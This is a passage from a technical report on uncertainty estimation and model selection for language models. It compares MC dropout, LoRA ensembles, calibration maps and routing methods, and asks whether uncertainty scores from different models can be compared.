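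The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on six sets of commonsense and science questions with fixed answers. For unfamiliar questions, they trained it on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and tested it on two other science sets (a small shift) and on college chemistry and physics (a large one). The methods that sample weights or masks used ten passes. The first three columns give the expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the question sets. The last column gives the sum of the ECE and the accuracy on physics, which approximates a model's average confidence when the model is overconfident.

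| | ECE, familiar | ECE, small shift | ECE, large shift | Approximate confidence on physics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.121 | 0.126 | 0.354 | 81% |
| MC dropout | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.320 | 80% |
| LoRA ensemble | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.229 | 71% |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.055 | 0.078 | 0.138 | 59% |
| BLoB | 0.047 | 0.061 | 0.136 | 59% |
| TFB | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.158 | 63% |
| DALorRA | 0.041 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 63% |

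MC dropout barely improved on ordinary LoRA. All the methods answered between 42% and 47% of the physics questions correctly, so a confidence of about 80% was far too high. Dropout's lower ECE on physics seems to come mostly from higher accuracy (46.5% against 42.4%), not from lower confidence. The LoRA ensemble was only slightly better than dropout on familiar questions, which fits the earlier suspicion that models fine-tuned from the same starting weights end up similar, although its advantage was larger on the college questions.

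The pattern was the same for an older model, Llama2-7B. Its ECE, averaged over the six familiar sets, was 0.197 for LoRA with weight decay, 0.185 for MC dropout, 0.060 for BLoB and 0.043 for DALorRA.

The size of DALorRA's lead may be overstated, because researchers sometimes tune their own method more carefully than the baselines. In one relevant check, Zhang and colleagues replaced the learned probabilities with plain random masking of up to seven of the eight components, again with ten masks at inference. Even the best setting was worse than the learned version. Heavy masking severely reduced accuracy on two question sets and slightly raised it on a third, so no single rate suited all of them. Two adapters with the same dropout rate may therefore be disturbed to very different degrees.

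DALorRA also stayed competitive when it used a single pass, with each component scaled by its learned probability, instead of sampling ten random masks, so part of its benefit must come from how it trains the adapter. Sampling made evaluation six to eight times slower than with ordinary LoRA.

The main limits of these results for choosing a model are that they measure calibration and include no temperature-scaled version of ordinary LoRA. The table does show that adapter dropout left the model very confident on questions far from its training data, and dropout would have to correct that confidence to be useful in a selection rule.

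### Recognising books from the training data

One study did find a difference between familiar and unfamiliar text with dropout on. In *As If We've Met Before*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to detect whether a model's pre-training had included particular books. They gave the label 1 to 50 suspected books, of which between 10 and 40 were in fact new to the model, and the label 0 to 50 books published after the model's release. They cut the books into 512-word passages and fine-tuned LLaMA models to predict the labels. For each passage, they obtained ten predictions p of label 1 from MC dropout in LoRA fine-tuning, from BLoB, or from an ensemble of ten models.

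The main measure of uncertainty was the average of p(1 − p) over the ten predictions, which is at most 0.25. When ten of the suspect books were new, passages from books in the pre-training data scored almost zero after one round of fine-tuning, while some passages from new books scored above 0.2. BLoB separated the two groups best. Dropout and BLoB still separated them well as the share of new books grew, but the ensemble got worse. More rounds of fine-tuning weakened the separation. The complete detection system reached an average balanced accuracy of about 90%, but it combined 39 measures from all three methods, so this figure is not a result for dropout alone.

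The labels explain much of the difference. With 40 new books among the suspects, the model sees 90 new books, 40 with label 1 and 50 with label 0. A model that could tell only whether a book was new would give every new book a p of 0.44 and a score of 0.247, and every other book a p of 1 and a score of zero. High uncertainty on new books is therefore a correct response to contradictory labels. There is no such contradiction when a finished news classifier receives an article on a foreign topic.

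The measure also ignores disagreement between passes. A single run without dropout gives a value of p(1 − p) too, and Li and colleagues' plots don't show whether ten dropout passes improve on it. The study is better evidence about the effect of repeated fine-tuning. As the model memorises the labels, its uncertainty about unfamiliar text disappears, so candidates trained for different numbers of epochs may have very different scores on the same input.

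### Scores for whole texts

The experiments on adapters and books turned the language model into a classifier by keeping only the probabilities of a few permitted answers. When the answer is free text, the model produces a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary at every token, and the user has to reduce these distributions to one score.

*Distilling What Matters* computes mutual information at each token and averages it over the text. A user could average dropout entropy the same way. Once the text exists, one forward pass under each dropout mask scores all its tokens at once, which is faster than regenerating the text K times.

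Averaging entropy over tokens favours long answers. Suppose one candidate answers with only the name of a city, a single token with an entropy of 0.3, while another writes a 40-token sentence in which the name has an entropy of 1.2 and every other token 0.05. The second candidate's average is 0.08, so it is chosen despite being much less certain about the city. Summing the entropies instead gives 0.3 and 3.15, which favours the short answer here but would penalise a long answer even if every token in it had low entropy. Differences in how models split words into tokens distort the comparison further, although adapters for one base model normally avoid this problem.

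Another score is the probability of the whole text, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. With dropout, the result depends on whether we average across passes before or after multiplying. Suppose one pass gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.1. If each pass keeps the same dropout mask for the whole answer, the two passes give it probabilities of 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. Averaging each token's probability first and then multiplying gives 0.25, because it ignores the correlation between the tokens' probabilities.

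A third approach measures how much several answers to the same question agree. The user samples them from the model's ordinary probabilities, so the variation comes from the random choice of tokens and dropout is unnecessary. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. Deg and EigV both start from the similarity between each pair of answers. Deg is the average dissimilarity over all pairs, counting each answer's pairing with itself, and EigV estimates the number of distinct meanings. If four of five answers agree completely and the fifth has nothing in common with them, Deg is 8/25 = 0.32 and EigV is 2.

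Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested 21 methods on models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek families, using trivia questions, school mathematics and programming problems. Deg and EigV did best overall, although the results depended on the task and on whether the models wrote out their reasoning. Both methods need only the text of the answers, so they also work on models available only through a paid service.

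In the survey part of the paper, Ou and colleagues list MC dropout as a method that needs access to the model's weights, full training and a lot of computation. Requiring full training seems too strict, since other researchers add dropout during LoRA fine-tuning. But it reflects the main practical obstacle, which is that if a model was trained without dropout, we can't assume its response to dropout masks means anything.

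Agreement can also be combined with random weights or masks by generating each answer from a different draw. Zhang and colleagues did this on trivia questions, using the share of matching answers as the confidence. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 82.1% with DALorRA, 81.9% with BLoB and 80.7% with TFB. The comparison didn't include MC dropout or ordinary sampling from a single model, so it doesn't show whether random masks add anything to the randomness of sampling.

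When used to choose between models, agreement between answers has the same flaw as dropout: it can't detect a model that is consistently wrong. A model fine-tuned for coding that gives the same wrong date in all ten answers to a history question looks completely certain, as does a news classifier whose margin is too large for any dropout mask to change its prediction.

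## Studies of routing: can uncertainty scores from different models be compared?

Trusting the model with the lowest uncertainty assumes that a given score means the same thing in every model. Researchers who study routing, where a system sends each query to one of several language models, have repeatedly encountered this assumption. The studies below use token probabilities or agreement between sampled answers rather than MC dropout, so their numerical results don't apply to it. However, the conditions for comparing two models' scores are the same for any kind of score, including those from MC dropout.

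### When the lowest score identifies the best model

Suppose candidate i gives an input the score uᵢ. Let gᵢ be the map from the candidate's scores to its error rate:

gᵢ(u) = P(candidate i is wrong | its score is u)

If we judge each candidate by its own score, the best choice is the one with the lowest gᵢ(uᵢ), its error rate at that score. Suppose model A scores 0.2 and is wrong on 15% of inputs with that score, while model B scores 0.3 and is wrong on 8% of inputs with that score. B is the better choice, but a rule that picks the lowest score chooses A and nearly doubles the risk of error.

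For the two rules to agree on every possible pair of scores, a lower score must never go with a higher error rate, even across models. This means that whenever u < v, we need gᵢ(u) ≤ gⱼ(v) for all i and j. If the maps are continuous, letting v approach u gives gᵢ(u) ≤ gⱼ(u), and swapping the two models gives the reverse, so the maps must be identical. In practice, choosing the lowest score can still work when the maps differ somewhat, because many pairs of scores never occur together. For example, if models that are right always score below 0.2 and models that are wrong always score above 0.5, the model with the lowest score is right whenever any model is.

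A good ranking within each model isn't enough to satisfy the condition. In the invented example at the start, each news classifier's entropy separated its own topics from other topics perfectly, but the Business and Science/Technology classifier had the lower entropy on every article. If we ignore mistakes within each classifier's own topics, the Business and Science/Technology classifier had an error rate of 0 at an entropy of 0.03 and 1 at 0.15, while the World and Sports classifier had an error rate of 0 at 0.40 and 1 at 0.60. Choosing the classifier with the lower error rate, instead of the lower entropy, would be right for every article.

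### Candidates with different numbers of labels

Dividing entropy by log |Y| gives every candidate the same range, from 0 to 1, but doesn't give the values within that range the same meaning. Suppose each of three models gives its top label a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over its other labels:

| Number of labels | Entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
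| 4 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.24 |

If all three models are calibrated, each is wrong 10% of the time, so they should be trusted equally. The normalised rule nevertheless picks the ten-label model. It would still pick that model over the two-label model if the ten-label model's top probability were only 0.77, which would make it wrong 23% of the time. If the ten-label model kept its top probability of 0.9 but put the remaining 0.1 on a single label, its normalised entropy would be even lower, at 0.14. Without the division, the bias is reversed and the rule picks the two-label model.

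Choosing among the three models by comparing their top probabilities could favour a two-label model on inputs unlike its training data. Its top probability can't fall below 0.5, while a ten-label model's can fall to 0.1. Averaging over dropout passes doesn't help, because the same minimums apply to the averaged probabilities.

The experiments on combining teachers reveal little about this bias, since most of them used teachers with equal numbers of labels.

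### Evidence that scores depend on the model

Ou and colleagues plotted average uncertainty against accuracy for models of different sizes, using four of their 21 methods. Within each model family, larger models tended to have lower uncertainty and higher accuracy. A model that is right more often should be less uncertain, so this pattern alone doesn't make the scores incomparable. The scores are hard to compare if uncertainty doesn't fall in step with error, and the calibration results suggest that it doesn't. On trivia questions answered without written reasoning, the 1.7-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models were both far too confident, but by different amounts, with ECEs for semantic entropy of 0.66 and 0.51 respectively.

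Model size isn't the only influence on entropy. *When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026) tracked the entropy of successive tokens in four models on a range of benchmarks. It reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had the lowest entropy on almost all of them, while Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters generally had higher and more variable entropy. A correction based on parameter counts alone would therefore be wrong for the larger Llama model.

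Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*. They built a system that decides whether a software agent should act, ask the user a question or look something up. The system samples five guesses about what the user wants and computes the probabilities of the agent's next action under each guess. It then splits the entropy of the averaged probabilities as mutual information does under dropout, with guesses in place of masks.

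The system compares each part with a threshold, which the researchers chose using 240 labelled decisions. The best thresholds were 0.25 and 0.20 for Qwen3-8B, but 0.20 and 0.08 for GLM-4-32B. With their own thresholds, the two models sorted the decisions about equally well, with F1 scores averaging 0.714 and 0.711 over the three options. The uncertainty scores were thus about equally informative in the two models but had different scales.

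GLM-4-32B completed 33.3% of its tasks with the thresholds fitted for Qwen3-8B and 37.0% with its own. It also took more steps with its own thresholds (35 instead of 31), so some of the gain may come from extra checking, and with only 165 tasks some of it may be chance. A second version of the system improved too, from 29.7% to 32.0%.

In the worst case, a model's uncertainty score is low on everything. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) tested a system that passes a query from a small model to a larger one when the small model's answers disagree in meaning, which is measured by semantic entropy. The system was the most accurate of five approaches in 13 of 35 combinations of models and datasets. But the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 gave consistent wrong answers, with semantic entropy near zero on every dataset, so its queries never reached the larger model. If Gemma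 were one of several candidates, a rule that picks the model with the lowest semantic entropy would choose it almost every time.

### Comparing the entropy of sampled answers

Most routing systems score only the small model, so they never compare two models' scores. The method mentioned at the start of the report, which compares semantic entropy between a strong and a weak model, is an exception. Zhang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation for Efficient LLM Routing*, used GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral-8x7B as the weak one. They computed semantic entropy (SE) for both on 12,247 questions and measured the relative difference:

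δ = |SE_strong − SE_weak| / SE_strong

If δ exceeds a chosen threshold, the model with the lower entropy wins. Otherwise the models tie. With entropies of 0.50 for GPT-4 and 0.40 for Mixtral, δ is 0.2, so Mixtral wins at a threshold of 0.1 and the models tie at a threshold of 0.3.

The tie rule ignores small differences but doesn't correct for different scales. If GPT-4's scores were half of Mixtral's on questions that both answer equally well, δ would be 1 and GPT-4 would win nearly all of them. The formula for semantic entropy may also add a bias. As written, it averages −log p over the groups of answers, where p is the total probability of the sampled answers in a group. Long answers have low probabilities because they contain many tokens. Suppose each model's sampled answers all have the same meaning, but their total probability is 0.5 for one model and 0.01 for the other. The models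 would score 0.69 and 4.6, although both are consistent.

Zhang and colleagues used the winners as labels to train a router, which then chooses a model from the text of the question without generating any answers. They measured the share of questions that the router must send to GPT-4 to obtain half of its advantage over Mixtral. A lower share is better, and random routing needs about half. The table gives their best router on each benchmark, their worst, and the best router trained on human preferences or benchmark accuracy:

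| Benchmark | Random | Best entropy router | Worst entropy router | Best rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 51.3% | 27.3% | 60.8% | 49.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 48.8% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 46.0% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 50.0% | 38.0% | 57.1% | 43.7% |

The best entropy router beat the competing routers on all three benchmarks, but the worst did no better than random routing on any of them. The four entropy routers were trained on the same labels and differed only in type, so the type of router mattered at least as much as the source of the labels. The competing routers were also trained on different questions, which could explain part of their disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the model with the lower entropy gave the better answer, which we would need to know to judge whether entropies can be compared between models.

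### Converting scores into error rates

The obvious fix is to estimate each map gᵢ from labelled examples and compare the results. *UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) estimated such a map for one model in a cascade, which runs a small model first and passes a query to a larger one if the small model seems likely to be wrong. The task was to extract camera settings and similar details from searches of a photo collection. The models had 4 and 12 billion parameters, and the uncertainty score was one minus the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens.

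Kotte estimated g with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting map that never decreases as the score rises. Suppose four groups of 100 queries, in order of increasing score, have error rates of 2%, 10%, 6% and 30%. The drop from 10% to 6% breaks the order, so the method merges the two middle groups, and the estimates become 2%, 8%, 8% and 30%. Unlike temperature scaling, isotonic regression can adjust the map separately in different score ranges, so it needs more data. Kotte used 22,500 labelled queries. The theoretical bound on the remaining calibration error is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of examples, so halving the bound takes eight times as many examples.

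Isotonic regression reduced the ECE from 0.12 to 0.03, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.08. Kotte's cascade reached an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.93 for the large model alone. Its reported cost was 31% lower than the large model's. A cascade based on token entropy cost 11% more than Kotte's at the same F1 score.

The reported saving seems too large. The cost formula includes only the cost of the model whose answer the system uses, but the small model must run on every query to produce the score. The published costs imply that about 53% of queries went to the large model. Adding the small model's cost for those queries reduces the saving to about 13%.

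Kotte attributes the result to calibration, but a calibration map that never decreases can't reorder a single model's queries. Temperature scaling can't reorder them for a two-label classifier either. The advantage over token entropy must therefore come from the different raw score or from how the thresholds were set. Calibration could change which of two models is chosen if each has its own map, but Kotte did not test that case.

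He proves that a threshold on the small model's error rate is the cheapest rule of its kind for reaching a target accuracy. The proof assumes the large model's accuracy doesn't depend on which queries it receives. This was nearly true for the photo searches, where the large model's F1 score was 0.928 on the queries it received and 0.932 on all queries. It is false for the news pair, because each classifier's accuracy depends almost entirely on which articles it receives. Choosing between specialists therefore requires a separate map for each one.

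Separate maps still leave out the dependence between the models' errors. The news classifiers have no labels in common, so they can't both be right about an article. If one map gives a 15% chance of error and the other gives 8%, the implied chances of being right add up to 177%. Each figure can be correct given only its own score, but at least one must change once we know both scores. A small model that takes all the candidates' scores as inputs could learn this dependence.

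### One threshold for different models, tasks and languages

*Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference* (Chen, Chen and Yen, 2026) takes a simpler approach, with the same confidence threshold for every model. A model keeps a multiple-choice question only if its top answer has a probability of at least 0.9 and a small classifier, trained on the model's internal values, predicts that the model can answer correctly. On MMLU, a cascade from an 8-billion to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 83.2% with 36% less computation than the larger model alone, which scored 83.6%. Without the classifier, the accuracy gap grew from 0.35 to 1.26 percentage points for about the same reduction in computation.

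The same settings worked less well for a small Qwen model:

| | Llama, 3B → 70B | Qwen3, 4B → 32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small model alone | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| Large model alone | 83.6% | 79.5% |
| Cascade | 81.9% | 75.0% |
| Questions the small model kept (estimate) | 37% | 65% |

The last row is calculated from the reported savings and model sizes. The two small models were about equally accurate, but Qwen kept far more questions, and its cascade lost 4.5 points, compared with 1.7 for Llama's. A probability of 0.9 was probably a weaker sign of a correct answer from Qwen than from Llama, although the trained classifiers may also have differed.

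Confidence also means different things on different tasks. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested small and large versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. Their confidence score was the gap between the probabilities of the top two answers. They measured how well the small model's low confidence identified questions that it got wrong and the large model got right. They also sent the large model the half of the questions on which the small model was least confident, and compared the resulting accuracy with that from sending a random half.

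| Task | AUROC for errors the large model corrects | Gain over a random half, in points | Both models wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic classification | 0.705 | 2.5 to 5.6 | 11–12% |
| Reading comprehension | 0.612 | 1.4 to 4.7 | 21–28% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.510 | −1.0 to 1.1 | 64–67% |

The result for topic classification, the task closest to the news pair, is encouraging, though the AUROC ranged from 0.61 for Gemma to 0.80 for Qwen. On knowledge and reasoning, confidence was almost useless for deciding when to consult the large model, a decision that depends on both models' errors. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) examined the same question using semantic entropy, with two model families and three benchmarks, and found mixed results.

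Replacing each score with its rank among the model's own examples, as suggested in the section on benchmarks, requires no labels and puts the models on the same scale, but it doesn't give them the same error rates. Among the fifth of the knowledge questions on which each small model was most confident, Qwen got 63% wrong, Gemma 77% and Llama 86%.

Even within one model, confidence scores weren't comparable across languages. When Hossen and colleagues applied one threshold to all four languages, the share of questions sent to the large model differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. They then ranked the questions within each language and sent half of each language's questions to the large model. Overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that with the single threshold in seven of nine settings, so the uneven scores had little effect on it.

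A similar quota could force each news classifier to answer half of a batch of articles. It would prevent one overconfident classifier from answering everything, but it works only if the user knows how common each topic is. If 90% of the articles were about world affairs or sport, the quota would send at least 40% of the batch to the wrong classifier.

### Calibration on foreign inputs

An error map for choosing between specialists has to include inputs from outside each candidate's field. Suppose two classifiers each give a score near 0.2 to 100 articles from their own field and mislabel 5 of them. In an equally large sample of articles from outside their field, the first gives that score to 20 articles and the second to 2, and every label either classifier assigns in this sample is wrong. Both classifiers have a 5% error rate at that score on articles from their own field, but when the two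 samples are combined, the rate is about 21% for the first and 7% for the second.

| Articles used for calibration | Error rate of the first classifier | Error rate of the second classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar only | 5% | 5% |
| Half foreign, as with two equally used candidates | 21% | 7% |
| Nine-tenths foreign, as with ten equally used candidates | 66% | 19% |

If the classifiers are calibrated only on familiar articles, they look equally trustworthy, even though a low score from the second is much better evidence. The correct calibration maps also change whenever someone adds a candidate model or the mix of topics shifts. The developers of a single classifier can't supply its calibration map in advance because they don't know which other models it will be compared with.

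Calibration may fail on a new kind of query even if the original data were varied. *SeLMRoute* (2026) measures how uncertain a system is about the nature of a query. On familiar data, this uncertainty ranked the router's mistakes slightly better than the router's own confidence did, with risk–coverage areas of 0.090 and 0.097 (lower is better). But a rejection threshold set on familiar data did not meaningfully improve accuracy in a new domain.

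### Training a selector instead

A user with articles from every candidate's field, each labelled with the right candidate, can also train a selector to choose directly from the text. On AG News, the model trained on all the labels classified 94.6% of test articles correctly. It would choose between the two classifiers at least that accurately, since a correct topic always implies the right classifier. With that many labels, though, a user would no longer need the two classifiers, so the practical question is how well a selector works with 50 or 500 labelled articles.

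The most relevant results are discouraging for selectors. Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, trained simple classifiers on about 1,000 labelled questions to predict whether a language model would answer correctly. For comparison, he used the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's own answer, which needs no labels. The figures are AUROCs averaged over three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

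| | Same dataset as the training questions | New dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained classifier | 0.662 | 0.546 |
| Average log-probability | 0.681 | 0.782 |

On the new dataset of trivia questions, the trained classifier performed close to chance. More labels didn't help much. With 25 examples, the results ranged from 0.48 to 0.76 depending on the model, and with about 250 or more, the classifiers did not consistently beat log-probability.

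However, Nguyen's classifiers had a harder task than a selector for the news pair, which only has to recognise the topic. They had to predict which questions a general-purpose model would get wrong. A classifier trained on Qwen's mistakes also predicted those of Llama and Mistral about equally well, so it had mostly learned which questions are difficult. That is little help in choosing between models, because the same questions are difficult for all of them. His results still suggest testing any selector on text from a new source.

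Some selectors need very few labels. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* describes LoraRetriever, which represents each LoRA adapter by a few texts from its training data and picks the adapters whose texts most resemble the query. Developers could publish these texts with their models more easily than a full training set. The survey also describes UniRoute, which groups similar queries into clusters and records each model's error rate in every cluster. It sends a new query to the model with the lowest error rate in that query's cluster, after adjusting for cost. Because UniRoute predicts errors from the query's cluster instead of from the models' scores, those scores don't have to be comparable.

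### A test of selection accuracy

Researchers could extend the newsgroup test suggested earlier to compare dropout entropy with these alternatives. They could divide 16 of the 20 subjects among four candidates, with 2, 4, 4 and 6 labels, and reserve the other four as subjects no candidate can handle. The unequal label sets would test the bias from normalised entropy. Repeating the test with at least ten random divisions, and newly fine-tuned candidates each time, would keep one unusual set of models from skewing the result. Half the divisions should mix models of different sizes.

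The main rules to compare are:

| Rule | Runs per article | What it needs besides the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dropout entropy, 16 passes in all layers | 64, plus one for the answer | Nothing |
| Single-pass entropy, dropout off | 4 | Nothing |
| Mahalanobis distance | 4 | Statistics of each candidate's training data |
| Trained selector | 1 small run, plus one for the answer | Articles labelled with the right candidate |

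In the experiment on combining teachers, it is unclear whether the one-pass method had dropout on. A version with one stochastic pass would resolve this. The first three rules should each run twice, once with raw scores and once with isotonic maps fitted to the same labelled articles that train the selector. Fitting the maps and training the selector on 10, 100 and 1,000 articles per candidate would show when the selector becomes the better use of the labels. If calibrated single-pass entropy matched calibrated dropout entropy, the extra 60 runs per article would be unnecessary.

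The main result is selection accuracy on articles that have a right candidate. Researchers should also report it separately for each candidate's topics, because a rule that always picks the same model can look good if that model's topics are common. They should estimate the uncertainty in the results from the variation between divisions, since thousands of articles scored by the same four models are not independent tests of the method. A second test set on the same subjects but from another source would show whether the selector and the isotonic maps still work on unfamiliar text.

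For the four remaining subjects, every choice is wrong, so selection accuracy doesn't apply. The system should reject the article if even the best candidate's score is too high. Researchers could set the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of the articles that have a right candidate, and then count how many of the others it accepts. The trained selector would need a threshold on its own confidence. Under the other rules, any of the four candidates can have the winning score, so a single threshold on raw scores again assumes that different candidates' scores are comparable. A threshold on the estimated error rate avoids this assumption, but only if the calibration articles include some that no candidate can handle. Those articles must come from subjects other than the four in the test.
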